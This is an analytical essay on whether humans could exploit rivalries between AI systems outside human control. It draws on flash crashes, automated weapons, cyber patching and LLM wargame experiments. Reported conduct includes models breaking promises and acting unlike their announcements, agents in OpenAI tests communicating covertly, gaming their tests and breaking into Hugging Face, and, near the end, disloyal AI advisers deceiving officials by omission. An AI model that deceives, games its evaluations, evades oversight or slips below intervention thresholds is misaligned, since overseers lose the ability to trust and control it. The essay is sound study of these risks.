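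Exchanges can also monitor a clear number, the price, at every moment, and they know which account placed each order. A conflict between AI systems would have no single price, so humans would have to rely on signs such as electricity demand or network traffic, and a system that knew the threshold for intervention could stay just below it. Even a clear number is not enough by itself. Knight's staff could see their unwanted shares on a screen, but the screen was not connected to any control that could stop the trading.

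Trading firms mostly accept halts because they want the market to open again the next day, and because regulators can take away their licences. AI systems outside human control would have no licence to lose, but they might still choose to deal through people if they distrusted each other enough. Suppose system A will hand over computer chips only if system B hands over fuel at the same time. A human-run port could hold both until each side had delivered and insist on waiting a day before releasing them. That day would let officials learn about the deal and make an offer of their own. The arrangement would last only until the systems found a way to exchange goods directly.

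A halt could also remove humans' chance to gain influence from the rivalry, because it could give the AI systems time to settle their dispute. CME's five-second pause stopped trades but let traders revise their orders. Similarly, a halt that stopped attacks but not messages would let rivals negotiate. By the earlier estimate, two AI systems might settle a dispute in between 27 minutes and five hours. A 15-minute halt would probably be too short for them to do so, but also too short for a government to act. An overnight halt would give officials time to meet, but it would also give the systems more than enough time to make peace. Halts are therefore better suited to limiting damage than to gaining influence.

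The magnet effect could be worse between enemies than between investors. If a grid operator announced that it would cut the power once fighting had destroyed a tenth of either side's computers, the stronger system would have a reason to win before that point. The weaker one might sacrifice some of its own computers to trigger the cut and save the rest. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce both incentives, but the systems would have a good idea of it after the first power cut.

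## Evidence from automated weapons and cyberattacks

In a flash war, automated weapons on opposing sides would react to one another so quickly that the fighting would escalate before commanders could intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares the danger to flash crashes in automated markets. Exchanges can halt trading, but battlefields have no such safeguard, as the think tank CNAS points out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018).

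A flash war could begin without either side choosing to fight. Suppose a drone from country A strays towards a warship from country B:

1. The ship's software switches on its targeting radar as a precaution.
2. The drone's software treats targeting radar as preparation for an attack, and fires at it.
3. The ship's software treats the missile as the start of an attack, and fires at every drone within range.
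4. Country A's other drones respond to that.

Each rule looks defensive on its own. Both sides may have tested their own software thoroughly, but they could not test how the two sets of rules would interact, because neither side knew the other's. Scharre raised this problem in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions and machines take over most of the fighting. Scharre imagines swarms of thousands of drones on each side, with people watching like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in each move. He thinks this might take several decades to happen.

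### Weapon speed and decision speed

The value of a faster decision depends on how long the weapon takes to arrive. The table uses an assumed decision time of one minute for people and almost zero for a computer.

| Threat | Time to impact | Time left after a one-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missile from another continent | 30 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Missile first seen 25 km from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second | 83 seconds | 23 seconds |
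| The same missile flying three times as fast | 28 seconds | None |
| Command sent through a computer network | Less than a second | None |

Letting a computer decide how to respond to an intercontinental missile saves about 3 per cent of the flight time, but it gives up the chance to wait for more sensors to confirm or contradict the warning, which is how officers recognised several nuclear false alarms. Only a computer could respond in time to the fastest missile approaching a ship. Flash wars are therefore most plausible in cyber conflict, at close range, and with weapons such as lasers that hit almost instantly.

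A conflict lasting seconds could still start a crisis that goes on for days. If programs attacking each other damaged computers that also carried missile warnings, the side that lost its warnings might suspect that a nuclear attack was coming.

### Automatic defences and the Patriot shootings

Militaries have used automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, has an "auto-special" mode in which it launches missiles at anything it has identified as a hostile plane or missile unless a human operator aborts the strike (Klare 2018, reviewing Scharre's book *Army of None*).

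A human operator can have very little time to abort an automated weapon's attack. In January 2024, a cruise missile launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. The Phalanx can find and shoot at targets automatically. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers a mile in six seconds.

The best-documented mistakes involve Patriot, an American land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw an object on their screen marked as an anti-radar missile heading for them. Their equipment sent it an electronic query, which friendly aircraft normally answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was a British Tornado aircraft returning to base, and both men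 on board died.

The British inquiry found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily ask others which aircraft were nearby. Their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

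The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was tracking the aircraft, assumed the radar was an enemy's, and fired at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot unit, but nobody died. On 2 April, another Patriot unit detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to get ready but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, shooting down an American Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

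In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board also reported that American and allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in an area with about 60 Patriot units. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one per 20,000 missions, so a mistake that almost never appeared in testing could still kill people in war.

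In the Tornado case, a person made the final decision and had a minute to make it. The crew still made the mistake because nearly everything they knew came from the system whose classification they needed to check. An extra minute would have helped only if they could have used it to call someone with a different radar or a list of friendly flights.

People can also make mistakes when the computer is right. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, as an attacking plane might. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, during a fight with Iranian gunboats.

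### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Buildings do not move, so a decision to attack one can usually wait. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, and there is no final count.

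The Associated Press found that at least one American missile had hit the school, according to its report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. By mid-September, the American government had not directly accepted responsibility or published the Pentagon's investigation. Most of what is known about AI's role therefore comes from unnamed officials.

According to American media reports relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), Pentagon investigators blamed the attack on an Iranian primary school on poor intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Analysts had identified the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence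 database.

Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent information. Maven is a Palantir platform that combines battlefield intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources added that Maven had put the school on a list of sites recommended for attack. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this lack of assessment to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

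The UN mission went further than the reported Pentagon findings, concluding that American forces had aimed at the school building itself and had acted recklessly by failing to verify what it was, as Anzalone recounts in *UN Report* (2026). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Both the mission and the unnamed officials point to outdated intelligence to explain why the check failed, which is a separate question from whether anyone committed a crime.

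### Whether people can check targets at this pace

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, because the technology reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a commentary published two weeks later, describes Maven as making targeting decisions ten times faster without any loss of analytical judgement. The reports about Minab give reason to doubt that no judgement was lost.

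Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the work of compiling target lists from hours to minutes. Analysts do not automatically check the targets faster as a result. Suppose a list of 500 targets used to take ten hours to compile, and 20 analysts then divided the list and spent an hour checking each target, for a total of 35 hours. If software compiles the list in ten minutes, the job still takes a little over 25 hours. To make the whole job ten times faster, the analysts would have to finish checking in 200 minutes, or eight minutes per target.

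Some people want the law to guarantee a minimum time for the decision. The American advocacy group ARI, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), proposed at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence and a right for commanders to waive the rule. Five seconds might let an operator stop an obvious mistake, but it is far too short to discover, for example, that a building has become a school.

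More time might not have saved the school in Minab either. If the reports are accurate, an analyst who spent an hour rereading the main database would still have found the school listed as a military site. To correct the error, the analyst would have needed a recent photograph or access to the note from 2019. Speed probably made people less likely to look for these, but the note had gone unused for more than six years when the war began.

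Humans watching rival AI systems may be slow to notice a change as well as slow to decide how to respond. One office may already have evidence that two systems are no longer allies, while the officials who could make an offer are still relying on an old assessment that they are. Connecting the two offices in advance could save more time than speeding up their meetings.

Governments may also know something long before they are willing to act on it publicly. American officials said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. More than four months later, military leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind it, according to three sources cited in Egypt Independent's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By 23 October, 237 days after the strike, the Pentagon had not published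 its findings.

### Attacking and repairing computer networks

When someone discloses a flaw in widely used software, its users need to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw, and they have much less time to do so than they used to. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took 63 days on average to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks such attacks, reported in January 2026 that about 29 per cent of the flaws first exploited in 2025 were exploited on or before the day of their public disclosure, up from about 24 per cent a year earlier.

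Patching has not kept up with attacks. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws in devices that connect organisations to the internet, such as firewalls. The median time to patch them was 32 days, and organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of them within the year studied. If attacks begin after five days, an organisation that patches after 32 days is exposed for 27. These figures cover different sets of flaws, and attackers never exploit most flaws, so the typical organisation is safer than this subtraction suggests.

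On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws in the programming language, The Next Web reported. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed.

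The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). This was a quick way to gain time, because an organisation can restrict its own site without anyone else's agreement and restore access after patching. It works only if the organisation can do without normal service for a while, which might be much harder for a hospital or a power company than for a broadcaster.

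By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. Fears of an immediate catastrophe were therefore exaggerated, at least for the first five days. It is hard to know how much the restrictions helped, because many sites that stayed open seem to have escaped attack too.

Humans could use the same method if rival AI systems began attacking each other through shared networks. A water company could disconnect its pumps from the internet within minutes and decide later which side, if either, to help. Disconnecting would protect the water supply if neither system had already broken in, but it would not give the company any influence over them.

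### No documented flash war

There is no documented case of opposing autonomous systems escalating a real exchange beyond their commanders' control. In the Patriot shootings, one side mistakenly fired on its own allies. The F-16 pilot's attack on the Patriot radar came closer, because one side's warning led the other to fire, but a person took the shot and the exchange stopped there.

Automated cyberweapons have escaped their makers' control, though not in an exchange with an opposing program. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself, to damage organisations in Ukraine. It soon reached computers around the world, including some in Russia, and an American official later estimated the damage at 10 billion dollars.

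NotPetya also shows how a very fast attack can be followed by a much longer period in which to bargain. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers within hours, but took ten days to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. An outsider with something Maersk needed would have had those ten days to bargain. An AI system working 33 times faster, the ratio for the Bun rewrite, would finish the repairs in about seven hours.

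The lack of a documented flash war is only weak evidence that one is unlikely, because there have been few opportunities for one and governments might keep one secret. Scharre notes that militaries have not widely used the automatic modes of their defences in conflicts, and that people still remotely controlled most of the drones in Ukraine when he gave the interview. The opportunities are probably increasing, since both sides in Ukraine are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors that use autonomous AI, according to the Lowy Institute's commentary.

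### Why commanders might keep control

Militaries have good reasons not to let machines act faster than people can control them. Senior American officers often say they want humans "in the loop", although Scharre points out that this is not official policy. They know that AI makes mistakes and that an enemy may behave in ways nobody tested for. People can also follow vague orders. A captain told to defend the ship without starting a war can usually make a sensible judgement, even if unsure exactly what the order means. Scharre doubts that more autonomy would make a situation like the Cuban missile crisis safer.

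Competition may lead a military that values human control to give it up out of fear that its enemy already has. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors used machines that made bad decisions but made them faster. Klare quotes Scharre's observation that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seems to be the assumption that others might build them.

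A state might even give up control on purpose. The Lowy Institute's commentary describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. In theory this could deter the Soviets, because the choice to start a fight would be theirs alone. But the Americans would have to convince Moscow that the weapons were automatic, and a technical fault could start a war.

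Penn CERL, a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that unless all sides can halt an escalation, keeping a human in the loop may only delay it. Intervention could even make matters worse by adding uncertainty. This argument seems too pessimistic for slow weapons, where an hour's delay can expose a mistake. It is more convincing for close-range fighting, where a side that pauses alone may lose its forces before the enemy stops.

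These arguments apply only partly to rival AI systems outside human control. Flash war is dangerous because human commanders react more slowly than their weapons. An AI system commanding its own weapons might be able to recognise an accident and call off the attack within seconds, if it could supervise all its parts. Accidental wars between such systems could then be rarer than between human militaries with the same weapons, but humans would also have less time to take advantage of any that occurred.

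Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has moved much more slowly than the technology. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

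Even if the experts finish on time, the draft will arrive about 15 years after the talks began. AI systems that had escaped human control would have no reason to obey its rules. The rules could still matter if governments adopted them before any escape, because a limit on how many weapons can fire without human approval would also limit how many a rival AI system could take over and use at once.

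## Experiments in which AI systems compete

Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries, armies and businesses and recorded how they treated their rivals. The models often attacked early, broke many of their promises and made no concessions in nuclear crises. They also colluded in games that rewarded cooperation. No one has documented a flash war between real weapons, and these experiments are the most direct evidence of how AI systems behave towards one another. However, most of them are turn-based, so being faster gives a player little advantage.

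### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
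2. It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would actually do from a list of 30 options.
3. The software revealed both choices at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.
4. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of growing more violent by accident, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, though the models saw only written descriptions. Using nuclear weapons on the battlefield scored at least 450, and at least one side did so in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer; Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.

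The rules partly explain this. Whoever escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so players had little to gain by conceding. Real rivals might have more reason to back down, for example to keep their data centres intact.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. Deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Still, humans should be careful about setting short deadlines for an AI system that seems passive, because the system might attack if it expects to lose when time runs out.

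The models also often acted differently from what they had publicly announced. Gemini did what it had announced about half the time, and the other two models did so in 72 to 75 per cent of turns. Claude's actions matched its statements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but most of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. A government that had learned to trust such a system in calm periods could misread it in a crisis.

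The turns do not correspond to hours or days, but the amount of text allows a rough comparison of thinking time. The models wrote about 780,000 words, or about 18,600 for each side in an average game. During the Cuban missile crisis, 43 hours of recorded meetings between Kennedy and his advisers produced 260,000 words. One side's reasoning for an average game would take about three hours at that pace and ten minutes at DeepSeek's 31 words a second. Moving real troops and missiles would add to both times.

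Payne's results fit earlier research. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But all these models learned from human writing, including Cold War books that treat battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. They may have been imitating human strategists, and an AI system pursuing its own goals might behave quite differently.

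### People and machines at different speeds

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which drew on a wargame about automated forces. In the scenario, China dominated its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The human players decided how much freedom to give their machines and used those settings as signals, for instance by giving weapons more autonomy to show that they would not back down.

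The machines' speed led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. According to the study, machines will probably also be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

The machines existed only in the scenario, so the game is better evidence of how people might react to fast machines than of how such machines would behave. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, and in the game the mood changed sharply when the first people died. If rival AI systems damaged only each other's equipment, officials might similarly pay little attention to the conflict until the best time to act had passed.

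### From two rivals to three

Payne's games had only two sides, so no one could form or break an alliance. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of adding a third. In each round, every agent chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking while the others did nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and doing nothing while another agent attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played every version of the game 20 times, for 320 games in total.

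| Version | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful rounds before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

In the first version, 52 of the 80 games ended in war. The fighting nearly always began immediately, with only about one peaceful round beforehand across all 52 games. If rival AI systems behaved like this, humans would have almost no time to intervene between first contact and the first attack.

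The higher figure for three agents does not necessarily mean that they trusted one another less. If each agent independently had a 41 per cent chance of attacking, war would break out in 65 per cent of games with two agents and 79 per cent of games with three, because there is one more possible attacker. The game also does not let two agents join forces against the third, so it does not test whether a third party would gain from a conflict between the other two.

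In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two models, models that were already fighting rarely made peace. They accepted 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers, and the average match was over by turn 18. Such reluctance would help an outsider who wanted a conflict to last, but the scoring probably accounts for much of it. A win was worth three points, and peace was worth one to each side. If a loss scores nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever it estimates its chance of winning at more than one in three, and both players can easily make that estimate at the same time.

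Models behave differently when both sides can gain from cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied one game about sharing a network's capacity and another in which companies decide how much to produce. Over several rounds, the agents tended to cooperate, although each could have gained by exploiting the other's restraint. Whether AI systems cooperate may therefore depend less on their character than on whether they have gains to share. The same difference separates the two coin-toss cases in the theoretical debate about collusion.

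### Promises and betrayals in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a richer test because its seven players need allies. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game. In the main test, the model under study played France 20 times against six copies of a small model called Devstral.

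The researchers also tracked promises for four of the models, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out what France had promised, and another checked whether France's next orders kept that promise. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes, because failing to act also counted as breaking a promise, and the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders in the main test.

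How often the models broke their promises depended more on the kind of promise than on the model. All four broke between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay out of something. Humans bargaining with an AI system might therefore do better to ask it to stay neutral, as Britain asked of Spain in 1940, than to ask for its help.

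Alliances also seemed to restrain the models a little. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as it grew powerful. When the models could communicate, o3 scored about the same as Kimi K2, but when Duffy and colleagues removed all communication, it did clearly better. They suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. For most models, however, relations with the other players worsened as they gained territory. A leading AI system might also make enemies as it grew, and those enemies could become partners for humans once it weakened.

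One test resembles the position of humans facing a hostile bloc. Turkey faced six players who all considered it an enemy and had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Different models played Turkey, while a small model called Mistral played everyone else. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved very little. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time. A fake command from an administrator, which the other players had no instructions to obey or resist, worked 31 per cent of the time.

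An attempt in this test counted as a success if a player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if that player never changed sides or moved an army. Stronger models might recognize a fake command, and humans caught lying would damage the trust that later deals depend on. Still, the result suggests that a reasoned appeal is not enough to split an alliance if it offers nothing in return.

The prompt, the written instructions given to a model, had a large effect on aggression. With the original prompt, Mistral kept its units in place 59 per cent of the time. A prompt that described its units as conquerors and every pause as a defeat cut this to 24 per cent. Devstral's wins as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten. Because a researcher can change these rates with a few sentences, it is risky to treat any of them as a fixed property of AI.

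This experiment does allow a rough conversion into real time. The software gave each model 30 seconds to reply before it tried again. If every first reply arrived on time, a turn with three rounds of messages and one of orders would involve at most two minutes of waiting. A game from 1901 to 1925 has 50 such turns, so it would take under two hours, plus a little for smaller steps. An outsider who needed a day to consult colleagues would miss the whole game.

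People have played Diplomacy against AI systems with some success. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), professional players describe facing two earlier systems, Cicero and Diplodocus. One player recalls adapting well enough to match Diplodocus for a long time in one tournament. But all players' moves in Diplomacy take effect at the same time, so a fast player cannot make a second move while a slow one is still thinking about the first.

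### How stable the coalitions are

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied alliances more formally. In 2,400 trials, they asked agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to sort themselves into teams. A set of teams counted as stable if no agent would rather be in another team. With ordinary prompts, 42 per cent of the results were stable. A prompt that guided the agents through a structured comparison of the possible teams raised this to 73 per cent.

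Much of the instability came from inconsistent answers. A model might prefer team A when asked once and team B when asked again, especially if the two were almost equally good. Suppose a set of teams depends on ten close decisions, and the agents would repeat each one 95 per cent of the time. The chance that they would repeat all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. More capable systems would probably be more consistent, so openings caused by inconsistency could become rarer.

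The model behind the experiment also suggests why rivals might not all unite. A team's value is what its members can do together minus a penalty for coordination, which grows faster than the size of the team. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two agents form a team worth 0.21, or about 0.10 each. A third agent adds skills but lowers the total to 0.07, or about 0.02 each, so the first two are better off without it. The left-out agent would be a natural partner for humans. However, AI systems that could inspect one another's code might coordinate much more easily than the model assumes.

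Neither Duffy and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues recorded how long the agents' alliances lasted. There is therefore no AI figure to compare with the average of about nine years for alliances between states, and no direct measurement of how quickly AI agents find new partners after falling out with an ally.

### Markets where replying first wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market of the same name, in which some AI agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a building contractor and others acted for the businesses. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

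Each customer's agent was supposed to find the cheapest business that met every requirement, but the agents mostly took the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than that of any other competitive factor they measured. The effect was sometimes weaker. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the first contractor 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

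The agents also did worse when they had more choice. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think this was partly because the agents accepted poor early offers. *PriceBench* (2026), a later test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after checking that the model is not simply taking the first option.

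A slow human bidder in such a market could lose without anyone considering the bid. Suppose an AI system asks for electricity one evening, and two AI-run suppliers reply within seconds. The next morning, a human-run utility offers the same power at half the price. If the buyer behaves like the shopping agents, it has already signed a contract, so an even lower price would not have helped the utility. The utility would have needed a standing offer that its own software could send within a second. A daily batch auction, like the much faster ones proposed for share trading, would also help, but humans could impose one only in a market they still ran.

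Powerful AI systems would probably be less hasty than the agents in the experiment, which were buying tacos with someone else's money and did not learn from bad purchases. A system choosing the power supply for its own data centres could wait for a better price and might even ask humans to bid. The experiment also had no human traders. Bansal and colleagues' software could include them, but they leave such mixed markets to future work.

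### Large groups and the rules they live under

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes the largest known case of unplanned coordination among AI agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and organised attempts to manipulate their own tests. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about how the tests worked.

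This supports the fear that AI systems will work together against human instructions. It is weaker evidence of how rivals would behave, because the agents faced similar tests and had little reason to compete. They could all gain from the same information, but only one of two rival systems can have a power station that both need.

Experiments show that the same agents can behave very differently under different formal rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the buyers, sellers and models the same and changed only how the market worked. Prices, the amount traded and the division of the gains all changed. The experiment covered only four families of models and five trading periods. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes other studies in which agents that were supposed to compete instead colluded and divided a market between them. It also describes one in which only strict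 enforcement curbed this behavior. Many of the markets in these studies had just two agents.

Human rules could keep AI systems competing only if the systems had to obey them. Rules that the rivals made for themselves might matter more, but scarcity could weaken them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents shared a fishery that would collapse if they overfished it. They discussed possible laws, wrote them as short programs and voted on them, and the software enforced those that passed. Making their own laws helped the group survive when fish were plentiful, but not when there were too few to keep everyone alive.

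An agreement between AI systems might fail in a similar way if electricity or chips ran short. Humans could watch for such a shortage as a warning sign, since it is hard to hide. But unlike the agents in the fishery, which could not get more fish from an outsider, rival AI systems could ask humans for electricity or take it from them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has tested whether people can benefit from a conflict between AI systems that act at their own speed. Anthropic's agents did not have to take turns, and they began fighting over a shared program within four hours of noticing one another, but no group of people was trying to benefit from the conflict.

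Researchers have tried some parts of such an experiment separately. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system that played a hostile state in a crisis with NATO in the Arctic. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which people played the senior committee that advises the American president on security. Combining the two approaches would require several AI systems that can deal with one another as well as with the people.

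In such an experiment, four or five AI agents could each run part of a simulated economy, such as a chip plant or a group of data centres. They would have conflicting goals and could trade, attack, send secret messages and form alliances at any time. A team of people would control a resource all the agents needed, such as electricity, and would have only the information a real government might have. The simulation would have to include physical delays, so that sending a message took a second but building a generator took months of simulated time.

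The researchers could read the agents' messages and records to find out when each split began and when the former allies had reconciled or found a substitute. They would also record when the people noticed the split, agreed on a response and carried it out. This would measure the window and all three parts of response time directly. Some of the splits should be staged, to find out how often the people mistook them for real ones.

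Speed would be the most useful thing to vary. Researchers could delay the agents' replies to run the same rivalry at one, ten and fifty times human pace. They could then give some teams a standing offer approved in advance and compare the results. They would need about 80 splits in each group, and more if several came from the same game, to distinguish reliably between teams that use 20 per cent of the splits and teams that use 40 per cent.

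Giving the agents something to lose would be harder. A model that loses a game of Diplomacy starts the next one at no disadvantage, and most of these experiments end within hours. Researchers could let agents keep their memories and resources for weeks, and take computing power away from the losers. The agents might still act differently if they realised it was a test. They would also know that the researchers could switch off the computers, which would give them a reason for restraint that a system outside human control would not have.

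## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Humans who are too slow to follow a rivalry between AI systems could use another AI system to monitor it. This adviser could track electricity demand and network traffic all night, detect a broken alliance within minutes and draft an offer before any minister woke up. But in experiments, doctors and members of the public have followed AI suggestions that they could have recognised as wrong, and have also made poor use of good ones.

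### The delegation trap

The delegation trap is the problem that humans who rely on AI advisers to keep pace may lose the decision to those advisers. It develops in four steps:

1. Rival AI systems act too quickly for officials to follow unaided, so a government asks an AI adviser to watch them.
2. The adviser produces reports faster than officials can check them, and every hour of checking leaves less time to act.
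3. Officials begin to approve advice unchecked, especially if earlier advice turned out well.
4. The adviser then determines which openings officials hear about, which options they compare and when they act, although they still sign every order.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes how faster threat detection forces military commanders to act sooner than their experience or usual procedures allow.

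Even a loyal AI adviser could end up making the decisions, as the well-meaning staff do in Aguirre's story of the slow chief executive. A disloyal adviser might mislead officials without lying, by leaving out facts. Suppose it wants system A to win, and A's alliance with B breaks down. If the adviser omits this from its morning report, officials may not learn of it until A has replaced B as its electricity supplier.

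Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, despite contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting kinds of error: errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission would suit a disloyal adviser better, because they leave no false statement for anyone to find later.

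### Advisers with ties to a rival

An ordinary adviser's mistakes would sometimes help A and sometimes hurt it. If the adviser shares an interest with A, its mistakes will mostly help A, and they will be most frequent when A is weak and humans have the most to gain.

If the adviser runs on the same model as A, A effectively has a copy of it to practise on. A could show the copy many versions of a staged quarrel, find one that it accepts as real, and perform that one. The adviser might also share A's goals, or recognise signals from A that no human would notice.

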